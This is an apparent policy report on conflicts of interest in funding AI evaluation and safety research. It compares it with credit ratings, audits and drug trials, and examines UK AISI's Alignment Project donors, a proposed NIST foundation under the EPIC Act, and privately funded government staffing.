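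But the study used Moody's as its benchmark, and Moody's was already taking issuers' money. It therefore shows that S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's, but not which agency had been right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that the higher ratings were better. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and more timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The suggested reason is that companies give the agencies they hire information that they don't give the public.

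Better information may not explain everything, though. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Better information and the wish to keep business could both affect ratings. A developer that funds an evaluator might give it better information and also expect kinder treatment, and a reader who saw only a favourable report couldn't tell which of the two had produced it.

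### Payers with an interest in the result

Unlike a plant in Gujarat, a foundation that pays for tests of other people's models doesn't need the models to pass. If it wants stricter regulation, it might prefer an alarming result, so any bias could run against the developer.

There is little evidence on such payers. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. This suggests that having someone else pay helps, even if that payer has a commercial stake, but the factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, so an evaluator that works with the same developer year after year may also come to report fewer problems.

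Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own, who might notice it. Changing the payer can therefore replace one bias with another, and informed readers offer some protection against either.

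Other arrangements don't fit neatly into either group. Drinks companies once helped pay for an American trial of moderate drinking through a health foundation, so the trial got the money from a charity even though the industry had an interest in the result. Drug companies pay fees towards the review of their own products, but the law sets those fees and a company can't withhold them from a strict reviewer.

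Most of these studies also take the question as given, such as how much soot leaves a chimney or how likely a company is to default, so they can't show what a donor left unstudied. Oostrom comes closest. She finds that companies tend to test their more effective drugs and to pick weaker drugs as the comparison, which gives a sponsor less need to influence the answer.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

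Nobody seems to have compared AI evaluation results or benchmark scores by who paid for them. The closest comparison by funder is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and tend to cite recent work. This bears on whose ideas spread but doesn't show whether a funder's model gets a better score. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), on industry's role in language-technology research, notes some benefits of company money, including evidence that academics who receive it publish more.

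The evidence applies most directly to third-party evaluators that developers choose and pay. Like the Gujarat auditors, they can be replaced by a client that dislikes their report. A developer can't replace UK AISI with a more lenient national institute. A gift to a public institute could still make its staff afraid of losing the money, but it wouldn't create the competition for clients that seems to have caused much of the bias in the Gujarat audits.

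The small number of AI developers makes the Gujarat remedy harder to copy. Random assignment worked with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. With a handful of developers and few evaluators able to test for, say, biological risks, it would keep pairing the same evaluators with the same developers. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation does more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets, but they add, citing recent American history, that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

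Small numbers also make bias hard to detect. If false passes were as common as false reports in Gujarat, and a reform cut them just as sharply, a study would need about 40 independently checked evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If the effect were the size of Cochrane's, and half of results were favourable to begin with, it would need about 200 in each group. UK AISI has tested about 30 models, which is below both numbers. For some years, therefore, a lack of statistical evidence for bias in AI evaluation will be only weak evidence that there is none.

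Measurement is a bigger difference. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could check each other's readings against it. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how much help with a pathogen is too much, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews disputes about the tests themselves. A second team could rerun an evaluation and catch an invented score. It would have more trouble showing that the first team had chosen easy tasks or made little effort to draw out the model's most dangerous behaviour, because honest evaluators differ on both.

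Carbon offset auditing suggests that this kind of ambiguity makes bias worse. Developers of offset projects choose and pay the auditors who check their claims, and those auditors have to judge things that nobody can measure directly, such as whether a forest would have survived without the project. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) reports the argument that such judgement calls leave more room for auditors to favour their clients, often without realising it. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study of 95 projects that had greatly overstated their benefits. Of the still-active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. The failures were therefore widespread, but the figure doesn't show that payment caused them, because it includes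 no comparison with auditors paid by someone else.

An AI evaluator also needs more cooperation from the developer than a pollution auditor needs from a plant. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and the backcheckers could arrive unannounced. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. Paying evaluators from a central pool could remove their financial tie to the developer, and random assignment could stop the developer from choosing its evaluator. But the developer could still give a lenient evaluator earlier access and more engineering help than a strict one, unless the model's weights were public or the law compelled access, as it can in the EU.

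## Company and foundation gifts to a government research fund

A donor to a pooled fund may have no test result of its own to influence or worry about, unlike a company that pays for a test of its own model. The fund's managers choose among outside applicants, and the researchers they fund may never examine the donor's products. The donor could still influence which questions those researchers study.

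UK AISI's Alignment Project pays for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend and stay under human control. Its donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models UK AISI also tests.

### Where the £27 million came from

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other backers joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new money and a total of £27 million. The fund now has 16 backers, but the announcements give amounts for only a few of them.

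| Backer | Joined | Figure in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), all British public bodies | July 2025 | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | None |
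| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | None |

OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what arrived in February. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the rest is public money because the British bodies have not published how much they gave.

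The split between cash and computing is also unclear. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes Amazon's credits as an addition to the £15 million, but the British government listed them among the fund's forms of support without explaining whether the total included them. The known contributions leave about £16 million of the £27 million without a named source if the total included the credits, and about £21 million if it didn't. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also providing computing resources. The project's website now offers researchers API credits without naming the supplier. Another part of the project offers companies venture capital in return for shares, and its size is also unknown.

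The Alignment Project's partners have pooled their money only loosely. Canada's contribution can go only to Canadian research, and it supports four projects at C$165,000 each for the first year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Other partners can also make their own grants on their own terms. The project is therefore closer to a shared application process than to a single fund, and such a scheme could give a donor more say over individual projects than a single fund would.

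### How the fund chose its projects

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 won funding. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million.

Applicants began with a short proposal. UK AISI's research sponsors, the experts who later advised the shortlisted teams, judged it on five criteria:

1. relevance to the fund's priorities
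2. feasibility
3. innovation
4. "actionability", or whether the work would produce something usable
5. the team's ability to deliver

A proposal had to pass all five. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). This is a sensible precaution against favouritism by staff, but it doesn't restrain donors.

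At the last stage, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to review and score shortlisted applications by its own criteria. A company could in principle have used this to pick projects it liked or avoid those it didn't. The guidance also asked applicants, under its fourth criterion, to consider how their work fitted "industry or regulatory needs". This gives some weight to what developers want, though a method that no developer will use may not improve safety.

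OpenAI denies using any such influence. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money would not affect the selection process and would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund could support. The dates make this plausible. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and UK AISI planned to announce its decisions in November. OpenAI announced its gift the following February. If the average grant was £450,000 (£27 million across 60 grants), OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects. But neither OpenAI nor UK AISI identified those projects when announcing the gift, so outsiders can't check whether they were the next 12 on the panel's list.

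The advisory board has a more direct role in the agenda. UK AISI expects the board's seven members to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One of them is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. He had therefore been advising the fund for about seven months when OpenAI announced its gift. The British government's press release about the gift, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists him only as a Carnegie Mellon professor. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, which is not a donor but builds advanced models.

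These ties don't show that anyone steered money towards a company's interests. Kolter is an obvious person to ask about AI safety, and the published procedure doesn't give advisers a vote on grants. But readers couldn't tell from the press release that a director of the largest named donor was helping to guide the fund.

A different conflict concerns the adviser Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI featured LawZero's project in its announcement and named Bengio as the founder, but did not mention his seat on the advisory board. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was more open about its own ties, disclosing that it had funded both Kolter's and Bengio's research. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but it doesn't seem to have published how it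 handled these conflicts.

### Rights over the results

UK AISI has published terms for researchers but apparently not its agreements with donors. The most detailed document is a standard DSIT contract, which covers only projects the department funds itself. Under this contract, researchers own what they produce, and DSIT gets a permanent free licence to use the work and let others use it. Researchers can spend grant money on publishing their results. They must keep DSIT's information confidential and have procedures for dealing with actual or perceived bias.

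Under the contract, DSIT reviews each grant monthly, can change the funded work with reasonable written notice, and can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. It can also refuse to let a researcher accept money from someone else for the same project. Under the published terms, a minister who disliked a line of research would have more ways to stop it than any company would.

Projects with other funders may face different rules. When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, UK AISI replied that any restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the funding source, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. It expected most of the difficulty to come from venture capital, since investors may want to protect commercial secrets. But a corporate donor could also ask to see a paper before publication or to delay it. Selective publication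 caused most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found in drug trials, so this gap is more serious than the missing figures for each donor's share.

Ownership is also slightly unclear. UK AISI told applicants that the licence belongs to "the Alignment Project", not to DSIT, and that name could be read as including the donors. This would matter little for published theory, which anyone can use, but more for software or an unpublished training method.

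### Why donors gave, and what critics said

The government presented the gifts as a way to increase trust in AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and argued that alignment research tackles it directly. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gave a more urgent reason at the launch. He said that progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development and that misaligned systems could escape human control. These reasons can lead to different funding choices. A fund meant to increase adoption would prefer research that reassures customers, while one meant to prevent disaster would also want research showing that current methods fail.

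OpenAI said it gave the money because developers are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of work. It wanted independent teams to test different assumptions in case today's main methods stop working as models improve. This is a reasonable argument for paying outsiders. The $7.5 million gift was also small for OpenAI, which spent about that much on research and development every five hours in early 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the project would bring greater focus to understanding how AI systems work, and Amazon's representative said free computing would let researchers stress-test the systems' safety.

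Much of the published criticism concerns the fund's size. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" compared with the sums going into AI development. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post written when the fund stood at £15 million, also described the amount as modest and the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The Alignment Project is large compared with other spending on alignment. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was worth about three times as much. ARIA's separate programme on AI safeguards is larger still, at £59 million. A donor with little effect on the AI industry can therefore still have a considerable effect on the few hundred people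 who do this research, many of whom will shape their next proposals around what won money last time.

Some critics have raised questions about independence, though not always about the fund itself. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the gifts to doubts about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah's letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict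 could be too serious to manage by recusal.

The letter doesn't mention the Alignment Project, but ARIA and Anthropic both back it, and each may score applications by its own criteria. The first grants came months before the letter, so the appointment probably didn't affect them. In a later round, one person could hold senior posts at both a public funder and a corporate donor.

### Research grants and tests under one roof

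The Alignment Project avoids the most direct form of funding pressure. The evaluator in the earlier example got a quarter of its budget from one developer, so an adverse report put its staff's jobs at risk. If OpenAI withdrew from the Alignment Project, university researchers and nonprofits would lose grants, but UK AISI could still pay its testers. Even if the £5.6 million had all gone into the institute's core budget, it would have been only about 9% of one year's funding.

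Research results also differ from test results. An evaluator may report that a particular model helps people make weapons, which could reduce its developer's sales or prompt regulators to intervene. A grant holder is more likely to publish a theorem or a training technique, which other academics can check without the developer's permission. Even an unwelcome result may benefit the donor, because a company that relies on a safety method can use evidence that it fails.

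But the separation is incomplete. One of the Canadian projects, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, aims to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. If the method works, evaluators could use it to compare models and set safety standards. A donor that discouraged such research would weaken future tests without interfering in any current one. Canada's public programme funds this project, so the example shows only how a research agenda can affect testing.

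The two activities also share an institution, so a harsh report on a donor's model could embarrass the leaders who had welcomed the donor's gift, and ministers might not want to lose a well-known partner. Narayan's written answer about the vulnerabilities UK AISI had found, published on Parallel Parliament, named OpenAI and Anthropic and then discussed the Alignment Project. Some press coverage did not distinguish the two activities. The headline of UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026) implies that the companies were paying for the institute, and a reader who believed that would have good reason to doubt its tests.

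The gifts can also fund testing indirectly. If UK AISI would otherwise have paid for some of these grants itself, the gifts leave it more money for testing, and losing the donors would leave it less. The government hasn't disclosed what it would have spent without the gifts, so it's unclear whether this happened. UKRI, which already backs the fund and does not test models, could run it instead, but applicants might then get less help from UK AISI's specialists, who seem to be a large part of the fund's appeal.

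The second round shows how uncertain such a programme can be. In February 2026 the government promised to open it that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expected to offer other academic grants. The delay is not evidence of donor pressure. Donors may have declined to give again, but DSIT's break-up was also pending, and assessing 800 applications is a lot of work for a body whose main job is testing.

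### Looking for donors' influence on the agenda

A researcher could test whether a donor shifted the fund's agenda by comparing its priorities before and after the donor joined. This comparison favours OpenAI, because UK AISI published its priorities at the launch, before OpenAI's gift, and the first-round applicants were responding to that list. UK AISI wrote then that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so there is no earlier list to compare. UK AISI also pointed applicants to the research agendas of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research for further ideas, which helps spread developers' views of what is worth studying but doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

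The fund's scope is narrower than AI safety as a whole. It supports research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and on how to design systems that don't try. Both aims assume that companies will keep building more capable models. UK AISI accepted proposals on governance and policy if they fitted these priorities, but a researcher who wanted to study whether some models should be built at all, or how to make developers pay for the harm they cause, would have found it harder to show that the work fitted. Developers might well prefer this scope, but so might an institute whose staff sincerely think that alignment is neglected, and the scope alone doesn't show whose preference it reflects.

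The projects that the funders chose to describe are mixed evidence on whether corporate donors influence the fund's choices. LawZero is building an AI system that checks hypotheses and has as little capacity as possible to pursue goals of its own. This is an alternative to the agents that the corporate donors sell, so it would be an odd choice for a fund they controlled. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety mechanism or whether developers need something more fundamental, which would be expensive for them. But Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models, and will test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which any developer would want regardless of the effect on safety.

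UK AISI has published the names of all 60 winners, but readers can't tell from that list whether a donor kept any project out. More useful evidence would be the 41 shortlisted proposals that failed, the panel's scores, any separate scores from the funders, and a record of who paid for each grant. If the independent panel had ranked the projects that companies funded below those the companies passed over, that would suggest that donors had changed the selection. Rejected applicants may not want their names published, but UK AISI could release the scores and topics without them.

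## Charitable foundations attached to government agencies

UK AISI dealt with the Alignment Project's donors directly. American agencies often instead use an affiliated foundation, a charity set up by Congress. Donors give money to the charity, which either passes it to the agency or spends it on projects that help the agency. In principle, this puts some distance between a corporate donor and the officials whose decisions affect it. A bill in Congress would create such a foundation for NIST, and the foundation could then pay for evaluations at the agency's AI centre.

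### Why an agency would want a charity

*Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (Armstrong, 2002), a letter from Congress's audit office, explains that an American agency needs a statute's permission to accept goods or services for its own use because it could otherwise exceed the budget Congress set. Another law forbids officials to accept voluntary work for the government unless a statute permits it or an emergency threatens life or property.

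A law passed by the U.S. Congress (1964) lets the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, accept gifts that help the department's work. The money goes into a separate Treasury fund, and the department must use it as nearly as possible as the donor specified. So a developer could probably pay for AI testing at NIST today, and could attach more conditions than under the CDC's gift statute, which covers gifts made "unconditionally".

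A foundation's main advantage is flexibility. It can ask for money, set up partnerships quickly and pay people more than the federal scale. In a study for Congress, *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations*, Gallo, Hogue and Sargent (2022) note that such foundations are generally exempt from the laws that govern how agencies are managed. Those laws cover internal auditing and public access to records and meetings, so the exemption removes some scrutiny as well as delays.

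Agency foundations can raise large sums. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has raised more than $1.2 billion since 1996. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports a NIST foundation, puts the average return across agency foundations at $67 for every federal dollar. The current bill would let NIST give its foundation up to $1.25 million a year. At the average return, the maximum would bring in about $84 million a year, more than eight times CAISI's 2026 allocation, though that money would be split between AI and NIST's other work.

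But individual foundations differ widely from the average. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had received nearly $21 million since 2009, including federal money, according to Gallo and colleagues. The FDA had given it at least $1 million a year since 2016, so other sources can't have supplied much more than $2.50 for each federal dollar. At that rate, NIST's foundation would raise about $3 million a year. Although one small foundation isn't much evidence, the FDA may be a better comparison than the average because it reviews the products of its foundation's likely donors, just as NIST's AI centre tests the models of companies that might give to a NIST foundation.

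A foundation does not always pass all the money it raises to its agency. The NIH's foundation has raised an average of about $50 million a year, but it gave the NIH only $22.7 million in 2019 and $13.3 million in 2020. It runs many projects itself. A NIST foundation could likewise commission AI benchmarks that NIST's AI centre later adopted, and a donor to that work might influence the tests without dealing with the centre.

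### The case for a NIST foundation

The Federation of American Scientists bases its case on money and staff. Every year since 2022, Congress has given NIST less than the agency requested, and federal purchasing rules slow its work with companies. The federation also thinks donors are interested. It cites a joint promise of $200 million from ten foundations and reporting that large philanthropies and individual donors had given about $1.5 billion to AI work by 2024.

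The Institute for Progress puts more weight on speed. In June 2021 a panel of forecasters predicted that AI would solve half of a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025, but AI did so in 11 months. Congress sets budgets a year at a time, so it can't know which new abilities NIST will need to test. A foundation could release emergency money for evaluations when a new kind of system appeared. It could also offer large prizes for better benchmarks, with less paperwork than a federal agency, whose head must personally approve any prize above $1 million.

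The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also supports the idea. Its *To Do* (2025) argues that a foundation would improve research, standard-setting and the commercial use of new technology, but doesn't estimate how much money one would raise. The bill's Senate sponsors, Coons, Young and colleagues, list Google among its endorsers in *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*. Google builds the kind of models that NIST's AI centre tests, though its endorsement isn't a promise to donate.

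Supporters disagree about how much say donors should have. The federation wants the foundation to tell donors explicitly that a gift won't buy a focus on a particular project, and to keep them out of managing projects. The Institute for Progress advises interested donors to tell Congress, NIST and the National Academies (which advise the government on science) what kinds of programme they would be excited to fund. That would help with fundraising, but it would also let donors start setting the foundation's agenda before it exists.

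Congress might also cut NIST's budget once private money arrived. The Institute for Progress says a foundation should not substitute for public funding, and lawmakers expressed the same intention when they created a foundation for agricultural research in 2014. The NIST bill would require NIST's foundation to explain how it avoids duplicating the agency's investments, but wouldn't stop a later Congress from reducing them.

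A foundation would also be slow to help. Congress authorised the NIH's foundation in 1990, but it didn't start work until 1996 and took another seven years to settle on its present focus. Congress authorised the Department of Energy's foundation in August 2022, and the department took nearly two years to announce a board for it.

### What the bill contains

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, or EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit outside the government, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). It could pay for research, benchmarks and laboratories, and support NIST's guest researchers with fellowships, housing and health insurance. The bill doesn't single out AI, so the board would decide how much to spend on it.

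The board would have 11 unpaid voting members. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first members from a list drawn up with the National Academies, if the academies agreed to help. Members would have to come from a range of backgrounds, including universities, companies, standards bodies, investors and philanthropy. NIST's director would attend without a vote, and no Commerce Department employee could be a voting member.

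After that, the board would choose its own new members. Each would have to be able to represent the same "area or entity" as the person they replaced, which seems to let a company that holds a seat keep it. The bill doesn't limit the number of industry seats or exclude donors' employees. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's bylaws do limit industry seats, allowing at most five board members from the industries the FDA oversees, out of a maximum of 17 appointed members.

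Under the conflict rules, the foundation's own officers, employees and board members couldn't take part in deliberations that would "directly or predictably" affect their finances, those of a relative, or those of an organisation in which either has an interest, including a company with which they are negotiating a job. A board member from an AI developer presumably couldn't join a discussion of a grant to that company. It is less clear that the rules would cover a decision to fund tests of one risk instead of another, which could help a developer without predictably changing its income.

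Donors would face looser limits. The board would have to write bylaws that set "appropriate limits" on a donor's power to decide how the foundation uses a gift or who receives it, but the board would decide what is appropriate. The bill doesn't stop a developer from giving while NIST is testing its models. The closest it comes to a ban is a requirement that the bylaws and the activities under them not "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of any government agency or programme. A board could use this requirement to refuse a developer's money, or it could decide that disclosure was enough.

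The disclosure rules are stronger. Each year the foundation would have to publish the source of all its support and any restrictions donors placed on it. An annual audit would include a full list of donors, and the Commerce Secretary and the head of Congress's audit office could inspect all the foundation's papers. The audit office would review the foundation's performance within five years. These rules would produce a much fuller record than UK AISI has published for the Alignment Project. However, the bill exempts the foundation from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings.

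The foundation could transfer money and property to NIST, which would have to use them under the federal rules for publicly funded research. Nobody from the foundation could exercise administrative control over a federal employee. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation, which would keep the money in a separate account.

Within a year of its creation, the foundation would also have to give Congress a plan to become financially self-sustaining within five years. This requirement could weaken the other protections, because a foundation that has to replace its public money will find it harder to turn down a large gift. The agricultural foundation had to write a similar plan, and in its 2019 response it described federal funds as a "critical component" of its model.

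The bill appears to have stalled. The House Science Committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in June 2024 (Brazille, 2024), but it didn't become law. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in both chambers on 1 April 2025. In May 2026, AIP's tracker page for the House version, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025), listed no later action, and the unofficial tracker congress.wiki (2025) showed none in the Senate.

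Lawmakers have since concentrated on public funding for the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, along with several other AI bills. The package, described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), doesn't seem to have included a foundation. Obernolte also co-sponsored the foundation bill, the EPIC Act, but the table of contents of his wider draft law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no NIST foundation. If Congress doesn't pass the EPIC Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

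### The drinking trial and other disputed gifts

In 2018 the NIH cancelled a $100 million study of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were largely funding through the NIH's foundation. According to the Institute for Progress, the NIH had found that its own staff were colluding with the industry and hiding this from the foundation. Public officials had gone around the charity that was supposed to stand between them and the donors, whereas the usual worry is that a donor will put pressure on a reluctant agency.

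The study was called the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial. A finding that moderate drinking protects the heart would have been valuable to the companies, regardless of how alcohol affects the rest of the body. Similarly, an AI developer might welcome an accurate test of a risk on which its model does well.

Investigators cleared the foundation of explicit wrongdoing, but an NIH report suggested that the foundation's staff might have uncovered evidence of the conflict with better screening. This criticism is reasonable, though screening is difficult when the officials who could answer the questions are hiding the contacts. Congress continued to support agency foundations after the affair. In 2022 it raised the minimum the NIH must transfer to its foundation each year from $500,000 to $1.25 million, and the maximum from $1.25 million to $5 million.

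The same foundation had earlier dealt with a donor that wanted to influence who received a grant. In 2015 the National Football League (NFL) backed out of a $16 million commitment to NIH research on brain injuries after the agency chose a grantee the league didn't prefer. An investigation found that the process had kept its integrity, but that the foundation staff who managed the relationship had been too hesitant to rebuke the league or remind it of their agreement. The NIH kept its chosen grantee and gave up the money. Giving up $16 million would be harder for NIST's AI centre, because that is more than its whole annual allocation.

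The foundation that supports the CDC has faced criticism for taking money from Coca-Cola for research on obesity and diet. Coca-Cola has an obvious interest in whether researchers blame sugar or lack of exercise, but that doesn't prove the gift influenced the work.

The CDC Foundation has to review conflicts of interest before it accepts a gift for the agency. It also states in its guidelines that its independence from the agency is guaranteed because the CDC's director has no seat on its board. The criticism about Coca-Cola concerns independence from donors, which this rule doesn't address. Gallo and colleagues report a more general defence, that conflicts of interest are rare and critics overstate them, and that researchers have biases unrelated to money. Researchers do have such biases, but nobody can be confident that conflicts are rare when officials hid one from the foundation that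 was handling the money.

### Whether the NIST bill would have stopped the drinking trial

The law governing the NIH's foundation contains protections much like those in the NIST bill. The foundation's bylaws may not compromise the NIH or appear to do so, and its board must enforce standards of conduct, financial disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules. The drinking trial is therefore a fairly direct test of such protections.

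| Clause in the NIST bill | Who has to follow it | Likely effect in a case like the drinking trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal over financial interests | The foundation's board, officers and employees | None, because the improper contacts involved the agency's staff |
| Limits on a donor's power to direct a gift | Donors, under bylaws that the board writes | Small, because companies with a private understanding don't need a written condition |
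| No compromise, or appearance of compromise, of a government programme | The foundation | A reason to refuse the gift, but only if the foundation knew of the contacts |
| Annual publication of donors and their restrictions | The foundation | Outsiders would know who paid, but not what the donors had discussed with officials |
| Audits and inspection of records | The foundation | Probably too late, and the records of the contacts might be at the agency |
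| No control over federal employees | The foundation's people | None, because the officials had acted on their own |

None of these clauses would have reliably stopped the trial. Publishing the donors' names might have helped most, because readers could have questioned why alcohol companies were paying for a study of drinking. But the first report wouldn't be due until 18 months after the foundation's creation, and later ones would cover the previous financial year, so a project could be well under way before the public learned who was paying for it.

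The bill has no rule on contact between NIST's staff and possible donors. It could require staff to record such contacts, and require the foundation to check those records and question both sides before accepting a gift. Officials could still leave out a meeting they wanted to hide, but they would be breaking a specific rule, and the foundation could compare their records with the donor's account. A NIST foundation would need this rule more than most foundations, because staff at NIST's AI centre have to talk to developers constantly to arrange tests, and a conversation about access to a model could easily turn into one about money.

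The bill also doesn't require donors to pay in advance, so a developer could withdraw a promised gift after a decision it disliked, as the NFL did. The bill would leave the 1964 gift law in force, so a company that objected to the foundation's limits on donors could instead offer its money to the Commerce Department with its own terms, although the department could refuse.

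## Staff, computing power and model access supplied from outside

CAISI would still need the companies it tests to supply trained staff, unreleased models and the computers that run them, even if it refused every gift and Congress dropped the idea of a NIST foundation. In-kind support is help given as staff, computing power, software credits or model access instead of cash. Little of it appears in a budget, so an evaluator can truthfully say that it takes no private money while relying on a developer for something it can't buy elsewhere.

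### Government staff with private salaries

Foundations can help staff a government office through fellowships or secondments. A fellowship programme recruits people, pays them and helps them find a host office. In a secondment, a university, think tank or company lends the government an employee, who usually goes back afterwards. Officials direct the work in both cases, but outsiders influence who is available to do it. The fellow or seconded employee may also hope for a later job from the same group of funders.

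In the United States, federal agencies bring in outside staff mainly through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets them take people on temporarily while another employer keeps paying them. The agency has to write an agreement for each assignment, covering the assignment's goals, conflict-of-interest law, pay and supervision. Senator Grassley (2023) described these rules in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which he suspected of using the act to put a billionaire's chosen people on its staff.

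In March 2022 Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic company of the billionaire and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid some staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). More than a dozen officials in the 140-person office were Schmidt's associates, according to a partial copy of the story, *The Real Brains Behind Biden's Science Office* (2022). Schmidt also had investments in several AI companies. In *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) argued that Schmidt was guiding federal AI policy while benefiting from it.

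Schmidt Futures reportedly couldn't fund these posts directly because of its legal form, so it gave money to a fellowship scheme at the Federation of American Scientists, which later proposed the NIST foundation. Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers, but Grassley's letter cites Politico's finding that White House officials sometimes treated Schmidt Futures and the Federation as interchangeable. In one internal email, an OSTP official wrote that another department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former Biden adviser. Aidinoff was a fellow for only six weeks, so the private salary was small, but it brought him into OSTP, where he then became acting chief of staff.

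Schmidt's spokespeople described the help as part of a mission to get talented people working on problems in science and society. But OSTP's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, warned of "significant" ethical concerns, and her legal team urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Tom Kalil, an unpaid consultant at OSTP while on Schmidt Futures' payroll, left after four months, following ethics complaints. Grassley later asked for the agreements behind every such assignment. The lawyers' emails are good evidence of a conflict of interest because the lawyers had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The emails don't show that any policy changed in Schmidt's favour, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it capture.

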